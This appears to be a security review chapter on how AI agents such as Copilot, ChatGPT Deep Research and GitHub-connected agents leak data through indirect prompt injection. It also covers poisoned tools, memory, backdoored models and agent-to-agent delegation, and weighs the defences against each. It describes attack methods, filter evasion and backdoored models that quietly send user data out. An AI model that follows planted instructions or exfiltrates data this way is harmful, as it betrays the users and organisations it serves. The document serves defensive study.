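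| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Click a link | Copilot's own web requests | – | – | None reported |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click a link | Picture in the answer, through Bing | 6.5 or 7.5 | By 15 June 2026 | None reported |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Click a link | – | 8.8 | 18 August 2026 | None reported |
| ReLeak, pictures | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary question | Picture in the answer, through Bing | – | 15 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
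| ReLeak, files | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary question | Link in a saved file, through Microsoft's background processing | – | 11 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, code | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary question | Direct connection from the sandbox | 8.6 | 17 September 2026 | None known to Cato |

The entries in the last column vary in strength. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than Cato's about ReLeak, because Microsoft runs the servers and can search its own records, while Cato's statement covers only what a research team knows.

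### Why the severity scores disagree

Microsoft scored SearchLeak 6.5, which counts as medium, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, which counts as high. Microsoft also rated it "critical", which matches neither score. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* attributes the difference in scores to whether the attack requires user interaction. Microsoft counted the victim's click as user interaction, while the database assessed the flaw as needing none.

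Both numbers come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which adds a value for the damage to a value for how easy the attack is. Take a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet, without an account or special conditions, and that exposes a lot of data but alters nothing. Version 3.1 of the formula then reduces to roughly

score = 3.60 + 4.57 × u, rounded up to one decimal place.

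Here u is 0.85 if the attack needs no user action, which gives a score of 7.5, and 0.62 if it does, which gives 6.5. The click therefore accounts for the whole difference. Since the attack does not work without the click, Microsoft's score of 6.5 follows the standard more closely.

Microsoft's score may understate the risk. The formula applies the same reduction for any action the victim must take, whether that is running a suspicious program or clicking a link to a real Microsoft site. Companies teach employees to check where a link leads, and an employee who checked this one would have found nothing wrong.

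The label "critical" comes from Microsoft's own severity scale, which is separate from CVSS, as The Next Web explains. Microsoft also called the ReLeak sandbox flaw critical, although its CVSS score of 8.6 counts only as high. That score was originally 7.4. For a flaw whose effects spread from one component to another, and with the other settings as above, the CVSS formula gives 7.4 with user interaction and 8.6 without it. The score may have changed because someone decided that an ordinary question to Copilot should not count as user interaction, though other changes could produce the same numbers.

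### What the repairs changed

The repairs mostly closed the routes by which data could leave. Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began to remove certain kinds of links and embedded pictures from outside content. The ReLeak repairs closed the picture route, the file route and the sandbox route on three different dates. None of these repairs stopped the model from following instructions in text it had retrieved. Copilot could still follow instructions in an unopened email in the summer of 2026, as it could in January 2025. Microsoft's classifier failed to block any of the three new attacks.

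Reddy and Gujral mention a more far-reaching change, options that keep Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. These options remove the problem wherever they apply, but they have the same drawback as cutting off untrustworthy inputs under Meta's rule, because Copilot then also ignores real messages from customers and suppliers.

Reddy and Gujral's first recommendation is to mark outside text with tags and instruct the model never to obey anything inside them. They argue that this hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak, but their paper does not test it. A finding by Ye and colleagues gives reason to doubt it. Models respond more to how a passage sounds than to its label, and the EchoLeak email sounded like a normal request. Tags on retrieved text would also not have stopped SearchLeak, where the attacker's text arrived in place of the user's prompt.

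It makes sense for Microsoft to close routes first, because engineers can check whether a server still fetches outside addresses, while nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably ignore a well-written instruction. Most routes also exist only because of a specific, ordinary bug. Varonis makes this point about SearchLeak, in which two of the three weaknesses were types that web developers have known about for years.

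Similar routes keep appearing after repairs. Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak by mid-June 2026, but Cato reported three flaws of its own, including one that also used Bing, between 29 July and 20 August. One possible explanation is that SearchLeak needed three weaknesses at once, so repairing any one of them would have stopped the attack that Varonis demonstrated but left the other two usable. The second use of Bing suggests that the June repair did not stop Bing from fetching outside addresses in every case, though Cato may have used a different Bing feature. Varonis recommends two measures that cover a whole class of routes: treating every allowed domain that fetches addresses for its users as a possible leak, and making Copilot's output safe as the browser displays it.

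New features also create routes for data to leak. Copilot's abilities to save files and run code make it more useful to employees, but each also gave Cato a way to get data out without relying on an image in the answer. Anyone who adds a feature to such an assistant should ask where the feature's output goes and which other programs will read it.

Microsoft and the researchers describe these two years differently. Microsoft said it had fixed EchoLeak and that no attacker had reached customer data, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported. For both EchoLeak and ReLeak, it said customers did not need to do anything because it had made the repairs on its own servers. Cato said that "too little progress has been made", as quoted in Faisal (2026), *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* had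 made a similar complaint before ReLeak, observing when EchoLeak appeared that the same techniques still worked on Copilot almost a year after an earlier disclosure.

Cato and Zenity both sell protection for AI agents, so they benefit when a vendor's own protection looks weak, but they are right on the central point that the weakness that lets an outsider's email direct Copilot has survived every repair. Microsoft did close the EchoLeak and ReLeak routes before the researchers published them, and nobody has named a victim. But its repairs have not become much faster. The full EchoLeak repair took about four months. The ReLeak sandbox repair took between four and seven weeks, depending on when Cato reported that flaw, and the other two ReLeak repairs took roughly 12 to 16 weeks.

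Finding such flaws is also getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed why Copilot refused and adjusted the next attempt. Criminals can run the same kind of search and have no reason to tell Microsoft what they find. During those 12 to 16 weeks, a company using Copilot depended on nobody else finding the same flaw, because the fix had to be made on servers the company does not control.

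## Leaks through the agent's own tool calls

In most of the Copilot attacks, data left through something Copilot wrote, usually a picture in its answer. An agent that can open web pages can leak data without one, because every page request sends text to an outside server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address of each requested page and commonly logs it. If an agent puts a customer's name in the address, whoever runs the site can read it.

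Suppose the purchasing manager asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The agent reads the page, sends a request containing last quarter's prices to the attacker's server, and writes an accurate summary. The manager sees only the summary. Software that checks the agent's answers for confidential data finds none, because the agent sent the prices in a tool call.

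### The Silent Egress experiment

In February 2026, Lan and colleagues at eBay published a measurement of how often this happens. They use "silent egress" for traffic that leaves a system or network without any sign of it in the assistant's answer. Their test assistant ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and automatically added a preview of any linked page to the context window. The user always asked it to summarise a page, and the page told it to send a secret, such as an access key, to a server the researchers controlled. They judged each run by the requests this server received, not by the assistant's answer.

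The researchers put the instructions in four different parts of the page and delivered the page either directly or through redirects. They asked for the whole secret at once in half the runs and in pieces in the other half, since splitting data across requests weakens any filter that inspects each request separately. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

Two of their measures matter most here:

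P(egress) = runs in which at least one request reached the attacker's server ÷ all runs

Leak@k = runs in which at least one of the first k outgoing requests contained sensitive data ÷ all runs

Requests reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs, so P(egress) was 88.1%. The rate was 99% with instructions to send the whole secret and 77% with instructions to send pieces of it. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless, so a checker that read only the answers would have missed about 400 of them.

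The researchers also ran the assistant 120 times on harmless pages, and no request reached their server. This shows that the planted text caused the requests in the attack runs. The researchers also take it as evidence that outgoing traffic is a very clean signal of an attack. But a harmless page gives an agent no reason to contact their server, so the result is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur in a company, where agents contact many outside servers for legitimate reasons.

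### What the numbers can support

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the context window, so the agent didn't have to search for it, and the standing instructions covered only how to call tools. The researchers still describe their success rates as a lower bound, because they used simple attacks and because larger models may follow planted instructions more reliably. They did not test a larger model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's results in *Trident*'s tests suggest that larger models are not always more vulnerable. The 88.1% is best read as the rate for an unprotected small model. The 95% may apply better to other agents, because any agent's answer is separate from its tool calls and need not mention them.

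For the runs that split the secret, the paper reports a Leak@1 of 26.3% and a Leak@3 of 15.8%. This is impossible as the metric is defined, because the first three requests include the first one, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. Either at least one figure is wrong or the researchers measured something other than what they defined. Their claim that splitting reduces leakage in the first request by 73% depends on the same measurements, so it deserves little weight. P(egress) does not have this problem, but it counts requests that arrived, whether or not they contained the secret.

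### Which defences worked

Lan and colleagues then tested eight defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each condition.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | P(egress) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instructions never to obey web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
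| Allowlist of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Rules against suspicious addresses ("redirect detection") | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

Telling the model to ignore web content helped somewhat, but the attack still worked in 20 of 30 runs. Reddy and Gujral had recommended tagging of this kind after EchoLeak, but the tags made no difference here and the attack worked every time, though the test used only one small model. Combining the two methods reduced the successes to 17, three fewer than with the instruction alone, and that difference could easily be chance.

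With the allowlist, the agent tried to send the secret in every run, and the software blocked it every time. This is an advantage over instructions because the block does not depend on the model's judgment. But the researchers deliberately chose a destination that was clearly outside the list, so any working allowlist would have kept the leak rate at 0%. The test did not cover data sent to an approved destination.

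Researchers at the security company PromptArmor found this kind of gap in two products. Willison describes their January 2026 attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that by default could contact only a short list of domains. The list included Anthropic's own service for developers, and the researchers got the agent to upload a user's files to their account there. The allowlist checked the domain but not whose account would receive the files. They had found the other gap in November 2025 in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, whose default allowlist included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests.

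The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. These filters inspect a request after the model has written it, and nothing in the described setup tells the model that they exist. The share of runs with an attempt should therefore have stayed near 100%, but it fell to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the secret in a form that the word filter missed. But then the rewritten requests should have reached the server, and none did. For the other filter, they suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when it is being monitored for such text, but they don't explain how it would know. In the runs with zero attempts, the filter had no requests to inspect, so those runs don't show that it can stop a leak.

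"Redirect detection" also has a misleading name. Its rules looked for suspicious features in an address, and the researchers tested it only on pages they delivered directly, so the experiment doesn't show how well it handles redirects.

The comparison still supports the modest conclusion that instructions to the model left more than half of the attacks working, while a check on the tool call could stop a request even after an attack had misled the model. The allowlist result is the clearest example, provided that nothing on the list can pass data to an attacker.

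### ShadowLeak: data leaving from the provider's servers

A company can check a tool call only if it controls the place where the call runs. *ShadowLeak*, by the web security company Radware, describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Radware connected the agent to a Gmail account and allowed it to browse the web. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent also read one from the attacker. It then took an employee's name and address from another email and sent them to the attacker's server in a web request. The user did not have to approve the request and saw nothing on the screen.

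In EchoLeak, the request came from the employee's browser, so a browser policy or the company's web filter might have stopped it. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the employee's laptop never contacted the attacker. Radware concludes that web gateways, endpoint monitoring and browser policies could not detect the data leaving. The company might still have a record of the agent reading the mailbox, but the user had asked it to do that.

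Only OpenAI's own safeguards could have stopped the request, and they blocked Radware's early attempts. The agent recognised direct demands for personal data as malicious, treated the unfamiliar address as suspicious, and sometimes searched for the address online instead of opening it. But these restrictions varied between runs, and the software that carried out the requests did not detect personal data that the model had put into a different form. Radware revised the attack several times and reported that it then succeeded in every repeated test, but did not say how many tests it ran.

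Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI now let ChatGPT open only the exact addresses it had received. Radware reported a way around this rule on 26 September, and OpenAI closed it on 16 December.

In January 2026, OpenAI described a check on whether the exact web address an agent wants to open is already public. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, collects addresses from the open web. If the address is in this collection, the agent can load it automatically, since an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, the agent must try a different site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites because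 trusted sites often redirect visitors elsewhere, and because a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. In Deep Research, OpenAI applies its check to searches as well as page visits.

This is a better test than a site's reputation, but an office agent may trigger the warning often because companies use many addresses that no public crawler has visited, such as pages behind a login. The user must then decide, and in Anthropic's test with a coding agent, people rarely refused a dangerous request. OpenAI limits its claim to leaks through the address and does not promise that a page's content is trustworthy.

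OpenAI already knew about the basic problem. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, says the blog reported a zero-click leak in ChatGPT in early 2023 and found little interest in fixing it. Microsoft received a report of the same problem in Bing Chat and restricted image loading in May 2023.

### GitHub: private data in a public place

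An agent can also leak data without contacting an attacker's server. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository and read its pull requests, which are proposed changes to the files.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on agents that use GitHub's official connector. In the demonstration, a user asked Claude Desktop to look at the open issues in a public repository, one of which the attacker had written. The agent followed the instructions in that issue, read the user's private repositories, and opened a pull request in the public one. The pull request contained information about private projects, the user's plans to move to South America, and their salary.

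All these reads and writes went through GitHub, so an allowlist that let the agent do its job would also have allowed the leak. The attack used GitHub's own connector, which worked as designed, rather than a malicious tool. Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then one of the newest available.

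Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not fix this by repairing its server, because the fault lay in how the agent combined legitimate actions. It proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the attack, which required the agent to read from a private repository and write to a public one, but it would also stop a developer from using the agent to copy a fix from one project to another. Invariant Labs had a reason to favour this solution, since it offered software that enforces such rules. Its argument about the server is still sound, because the user is allowed both to read a private file and to open a public pull request.

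In August, GitHub (2025) nevertheless began scanning the connector's tool calls in public repositories for secrets such as access keys. It blocks calls that contain secrets by default, though users can usually override the block. GitHub warned that the scan would not stop leaks of other data. The salary and the moving plans in the demonstration would have passed the scan, because neither looks like an access key. GitHub now applies this protection to the connector's responses too.

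In December, GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode and made a filter that cleans incoming content active by default. According to GitHub's documentation, an agent in lockdown mode sees only those issues, comments and pull requests in a public repository that come from people with push access, meaning permission to change the repository's files. This deals with the cause more directly than the scan, because the stranger's issue never enters the context window. It also hides ordinary users' bug reports from the agent, and sorting those reports is one of the main reasons to give such an agent access to issues. Aikido, a security company, found that versions of the connector up to 1.0.2 could incorrectly identify who had push access and let malicious content through in lockdown mode. Version 1.0.3 corrected the check.

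The same route appeared in another GitHub product the following year. *GitLost*, a July 2026 report by Levi for the company Noma Security, describes an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which start an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. In the tested configuration, the agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post public comments. Levi filed an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent posted the contents of a private file in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against such leaks, but they failed after Levi varied the wording. Nobody at the organisation had to ask the agent for anything, so no user could have noticed an odd request. An agent with access only to the public repository would have had nothing private to post.

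### When the user is the one extracting data

In the attacks described so far, an outsider plants text for someone else's agent to read. The attacker can also be a customer who uses a company's agent to get data the company doesn't want to share. For example, a financial firm may let clients ask an agent about its research reports without wanting to give them the reports themselves.

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, tested whether a user could rebuild the data source behind one of an agent's tools. Their attack, ToolSiphon, uses only questions a user could submit through the normal interface and collects only the agent's final answers. With 200 questions per attack, it recovered an average of 74.3% of the records across six datasets when the attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, and 66.3% without those descriptions.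 The best earlier method that the researchers adapted for comparison recovered 47.0% and 42.2%, respectively.

Ordinary use exposes a source much more slowly than ToolSiphon does. On a tool with health information, ToolSiphon recovered 82% of the records with 200 questions. Using 200 questions from each of two public medical collections recovered 24% and 41%, and using 1,000 recovered no more than 53%. Larger sources are somewhat harder to extract. Results held steady as the source grew from 200 to 500 records but declined at 700 and 1,000, so a database with millions of entries would take far more questions.

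Here the data leaves in the visible answers, so a defence can check them, but each answer may be acceptable on its own. Zang and colleagues found that a filter comparing answers with the source text reduced extraction but did not prevent it, partly because answers paraphrase the source. A model that judged whether each question was an extraction attempt had a similar problem, because the purpose becomes clear only across many questions. Of the general-purpose defences, standing instructions to refuse extraction worked best, but the attack still recovered 58% of the health records, 42% of a set of marketing emails and 63% of a legal collection.

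ToolSiphon does not bypass permissions. When a tool limited what the user could see, the attack recovered nothing beyond that limit, so the agent was not acting as a confused deputy. But of 4,626 tools the researchers examined across three collections, 56.2% had no permissions of their own, and anyone who can use an agent with such a tool may be able to reach the whole source behind it. Zang and colleagues recommend defences that track how much a user has received across all their questions. A company could limit that total, but it would have to decide how much of a source one customer may reasonably need.

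## Instructions planted in tools, memory and other agents

EchoLeak began with an email and the GitHub attack with a bug report, and in both cases the agent read the attacker's text during a task. Harmful instructions can also be in place before the user asks for anything, in a tool's description, in the agent's notes from earlier sessions, or in a record that one agent will read and act on with another's help. Companies tend to trust these more than a stranger's email because an employee chose the tool, the agent wrote the notes, and the other agent belongs to the company.

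### Tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, a tool's publisher puts instructions to the model in the description that the model relies on when choosing tools. Invariant Labs named the attack in 2025, and *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for it, classes it as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. A poisoned description is in the context window from the start, whereas a planted email has no effect until the agent opens it. The description can therefore influence the agent's plan before the agent has called any tool, including how it uses tools from honest publishers. In the benchmark's tests, attack text written for tool results worked far less often when moved into a description, so a vendor that checks its descriptions only with old email attacks will underestimate the danger.

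Scanners can look for instructions planted in a tool's description before anyone installs the tool. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools whose descriptions sound plausible and contain no obvious instructions. These descriptions still lead the agent to choose the tool and send it far more than the task needs, such as the user's prompt, the earlier conversation or the list of installed tools. The agent sends this data in an ordinary call to a tool that the user installed.

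On the small open model the researchers used to develop the attack, the agent chose the malicious tool in 86% to 92% of cases, depending on the kind of data they sought. On six other models, the range was 56% to 85%. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools available. It chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, and when it did, it passed on most of the data. The larger number of competing tools may explain part of the lower rate. The model's greater capability is a less likely explanation, since more capable models in the other tests tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow tool descriptions more faithfully. In most runs, the malicious tool was the first and only one the agent called, so the attack took the conversation but not the documents that other tools would have fetched later.

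Jia and colleagues tested four scanners on 200 of the malicious descriptions and 200 harmless ones. The scanners missed 97% to 100% of the malicious descriptions. One of the scanners, Ant Group's MCPScan, is designed specifically for MCP tools. It can also analyse a tool's code, but the test tools contained only placeholder code, so the result applies only to descriptions.

Testing of models trained to resist injection was also inconclusive. Two such training methods cut the selection rate on Llama-3-8B to 10% or less, but that model chose the correct tool only 18% of the time even without an attack. An agent that inaccurate would be of little use in an office, so the experiment is weak evidence about the agents companies buy.

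The tool call is a better place to look because the data is visible there. Software could check the call for private parts of the conversation. But Jia and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate tools often need some of the same information. A travel tool has to know where the user is going and when, so whoever designs the check has to decide how much more the call may include.

Skills, the written instructions an agent loads to learn a particular kind of work, are harder to inspect than tools. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports Noma Security's argument that most companies have governed tools, which they can observe, but not skills. A call to an MCP tool leaves a record of what was sent and returned. A skill works inside the context window, where its effect depends on the rest of the conversation, so nobody can list all its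 possible effects in advance. The tool calls that follow are still visible, but a log of them may not show that a skill prompted them.

### A connector that turned malicious

A tool can also steal data without misleading the model. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software, and it had published the code for its MCP connector on GitHub. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer with no connection to Postmark uploaded a copy to npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, on 15 September 2025 under the same name, postmark-mcp. The early versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms that the package became malicious in that version.

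The agent behaved correctly in this case. The model called the connector to email a customer, and the connector sent the email and confirmed this to the model. The extra recipient never appeared in the model's request, so neither a better-trained model nor a check on the agent's tool calls would have helped. The companies had trusted the connector's code. The theft was visible in the difference between two versions of that code, and the mail logs could also show the extra recipient.

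Koi, the security company that found the theft, described the tool as part of developers' daily work and warned that such a package can work normally for months before it becomes malicious, though this one did so for just two days. The theft had been running for little more than a week when the public database listed it on 26 September. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were losing a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them in active use, and 10 to 50 emails a day from each. The Hacker News counted 1,643 downloads in total, and one company can account for many downloads. Koi sells software that blocks such packages, so it had a reason to choose a large number, although it acknowledged that its figures were guesses.

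The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies that companies had already installed went on forwarding mail. Postmark told users to remove the package, search their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email. It also said it had never published its connector on npm before the incident. A developer who looked for the package in Postmark's documentation would have had good reason not to install it.

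### How common malicious tools are

In November 2026 OX Security published a survey of more than 540,000 software components and extensions. Its percentages are easy to misread. 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives two that matter here:

- Among the MCP servers that OX had flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning.
- Among the skills it had flagged, 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out.

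Both are shares of flagged components. If OX had flagged 1,000 skills, 440 would contain such instructions, whether it had examined 2,000 skills or 200,000. Without the number flagged, nobody can work out how likely a randomly chosen skill is to steal data. According to the news report, 83% of servers also had code that nobody could independently verify, and almost a third had no traceable publisher. It is unclear whether these figures cover all servers or only flagged ones.

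A flag also doesn't prove that a component is malicious. Snyk, another security company, scanned 3,984 skills from the marketplace ClawHub and found critical security issues in 534, or 13%. Human reviewers confirmed 76, or 2% of those scanned. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* reports a similar drop in a search for accidental flaws in MCP servers. An AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass by the same model reduced these to just over 15,000. A different model then checked a random 2,287 of them and upheld only 438, or 19%. OX may have used a more accurate method, but its figures need the same kind of check before anyone treats a flagged component as malicious.

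OX's earlier study of 15,465 public MCP servers is easier to interpret because it counted simpler things. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OX found no vetting by the marketplaces that list these servers, and *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) covers the same analysis. Some of the servers were on expired domains. Whoever registers such a domain next could receive the requests that agents still send there, even if the original publisher was honest.

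### A tampered model

A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines keeps its data away from a model provider, but it has to trust whoever prepared the model. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used extra training to add a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, to three open models. When a question contained certain everyday terms from a chosen field, such as medical care, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it out in what looked like a routine search.

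The backdoor worked on more than 94% of such questions in every configuration, and it triggered on between 0.1% and 1.2% of 5,000 general questions. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of chat quality, fell by less than 1%, so a company comparing benchmark results before choosing a model would have seen nothing unusual.

Zhang and Pei also tested two commonly used filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. Neither prevented the theft, because in this setup they inspected the text a search returned, while the stolen data was in the outgoing request. The researchers recommend limiting which servers an agent can contact, examining the contents of outgoing requests, and not letting the same chain of actions both read private memory and contact an outside server. They did not test these measures, though they accept that strict egress controls would reduce the danger. A company could also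 run the model in isolation, ask it questions from its advertised speciality, and record its tool calls instead of grading its answers. A backdoor that works 94% of the time should show up quickly in such a test if the questions happen to include the terms that trigger it.

### Memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or project decisions, so that the user does not have to repeat them. The software adds these notes to the prompt in later sessions, and the model treats them as coming from the user or from its own earlier work. Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful notes among them.

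Suppose a supplier's email leads the purchasing manager's agent to save a note that price lists should also go to an outside address. The manager finds the email suspicious and deletes it, but the note remains. The agent may act on it a month later while handling a different supplier's prices, when nothing suspicious is left in the mailbox. If the agent wrote the note in its own words, a search for the email's text won't find the note.

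Researchers at Cisco demonstrated memory poisoning on Claude Code in an attack called MemoryTrap. The version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, the part of the prompt that carries the most weight. In the demonstration, a user asked the agent to set up an untrusted software project and approved the installation of its packages. A program in the project then rewrote the agent's memory. The new notes applied in every project and every later session, even after the computer restarted. When the researchers asked where to store an access key for an outside service, the agent recommended putting it in the project's source code and gave no warning.

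No data left the machine in this demonstration, but following the advice would have exposed the key to anyone able to read the code. Deleting the project would not have removed the harmful text, which was now in the agent's own files. The attack had also changed settings outside the memory files, so a thorough clean-up had to include those settings.

Anthropic stopped putting user memories in Claude Code's system prompt in version 2.1.50. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post by a Cisco researcher, calls this the right fix for the attack path Cisco had found but asks how many other agents still use their notes, summaries and saved context without checking them. Given Ye and colleagues' findings on role labels, moving memories to a lower-priority part of the prompt probably reduces the problem without eliminating it.

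Anthropic also told Cisco that Claude Code treats the person using the computer as fully trusted. Programs running with that person's rights are therefore allowed to change the agent's settings and memory, and users are responsible for checking what they install. This is a reasonable answer to MemoryTrap, because a program with the user's rights could have copied the user's files directly. The poisoned memory gave the attacker persistence but no new access. The answer is weaker when an attacker can reach the memory without running a program on the victim's computer, as in CoSnitch, which needed only one click on a link.

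Memory can also carry an instruction from one person to another. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco explains that a single poisoned entry can spread across sessions, users and subagents, which are helper agents that a main agent starts. Habler wants companies to govern memory as strictly as they govern passwords and identities. It is probably best to check an entry when the agent writes it, because software can still record what the agent was reading and who supplied it. Someone who reads the memory later may not be able to tell a false statement about how the company does things from a true one.

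### Other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share a task that one cannot finish alone. In November 2025, the security vendor AppOmni showed that a user with few rights could exploit this feature to read a ticket they had no permission to open.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up a ServiceNow account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file one with instructions hidden in its description. An administrator then asked a Now Assist agent to categorise the ticket. That agent's job was to read and summarise tickets, so it called in another agent that could also change records. The second agent copied text from a restricted ticket into the one Costello had filed, where the low-privilege account could read it. Every permission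 check passed because Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of whoever started the task, here the administrator. The two agents together acted as a confused deputy, and either one alone would have been less useful to the attacker. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out and to give a user administrator rights.

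ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello also said of the finding, "It isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" (The Hacker News, 2025), and traced the cause to the default settings. Agents can recruit one another if the underlying model supports it, if they belong to the same team and if each is marked as discoverable. All three conditions held by default, and agents published to the same channel joined the same team automatically, often without users realising it. ServiceNow was right that customers could change the configuration, but the risky settings stayed in place unless they did.

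AppOmni recommends splitting agents into small teams that each do one job, and requiring a user's approval before a tool changes records or sends email. Small teams seem more dependable, because they limit what a misled agent can reach even if nobody is paying attention. Approval depends on users refusing dangerous requests, which the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely did.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such an attack succeeds. In the test system, an orchestrator agent delegated parts of a user's question to a database agent and an email agent. The staff database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the user was authorised to see it, so an unauthorised attacker could not get the numbers by asking for them. Instead, the attacker planted instructions in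 the public table. When an authorised user's ordinary question retrieved that entry, the database agent fetched the social security numbers, the orchestrator treated its reply as a legitimate next step, and the email agent sent the numbers to the attacker.

The researchers ran each of five models from 2025 a total of 3,000 times and counted a success only if the correct data reached the attacker's address. They report

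E = total runs ÷ successful runs, rounded up,

which is the number of questions an attacker should expect to wait for. The ranges below cover three sizes of database.

| Model | E if the attacker knew the database's layout | E if the attacker did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with one database, no success with the others | No success |
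| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

Keeping the layout secret slowed the attack but did not stop it on the three weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4 did better, often recognising the planted text as suspicious. But when Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model had paraphrased the attacker's instruction, and the paraphrase gave Sonnet 4 no direct sign of an attack. This matters to any company that saves money by giving routine work to cheaper models. Sonnet 4 also leaked data, though rarely, in a version without the email agent, where the attacker wanted the numbers copied into the public table.

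Naik and colleagues warn that even a success rate of one in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that every employee asks one question a day, has access to the private data, and retrieves the poisoned entry each time. Few companies come close to meeting these conditions, so exposure would usually take longer. Staff might also notice a problem, because the share of correct answers to users' own questions fell from at least 92% to between 62% and 95% while the planted text was in the database.

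The researchers recommend checking what people can enter into the database and monitoring every message between agents, but they did not test either. In their mixed system, another model had already rephrased the instruction by the time it reached the orchestrator, so the database entry seems the better place to look for malicious wording.

### What inspection before installation can establish

Before installing a tool, a company can check who publishes it, whether the publisher's documentation mentions it, what access it requests, and whether its description contains overt commands to the model. Checking the publisher would have worked against postmark-mcp from the first day, when the code was still harmless. A company that also stayed on the version it had examined would not have received version 1.0.16 until someone had reviewed the change, although this policy delays security fixes too.

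The company cannot learn how the tool will behave later. A scan of version 1.0.15 would have found no theft because that version did not steal data. If a connector runs on its publisher's server, the publisher can change it without sending the company anything to examine. *ContextLeak* reports that a tool description can also pass inspection and still lead a model to disclose private data when the model reads it alongside a real conversation.

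A scanner's approval also reveals little about a skill's publisher. In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) reports that the security firm AIR got a fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The skill reportedly reached 26,000 agents. It was harmless, so the scanners were not necessarily wrong to approve it, and the test does not measure how often they would miss a malicious skill. The test does suggest that an unknown publisher can reach thousands of agents without anyone establishing the publisher's identity.

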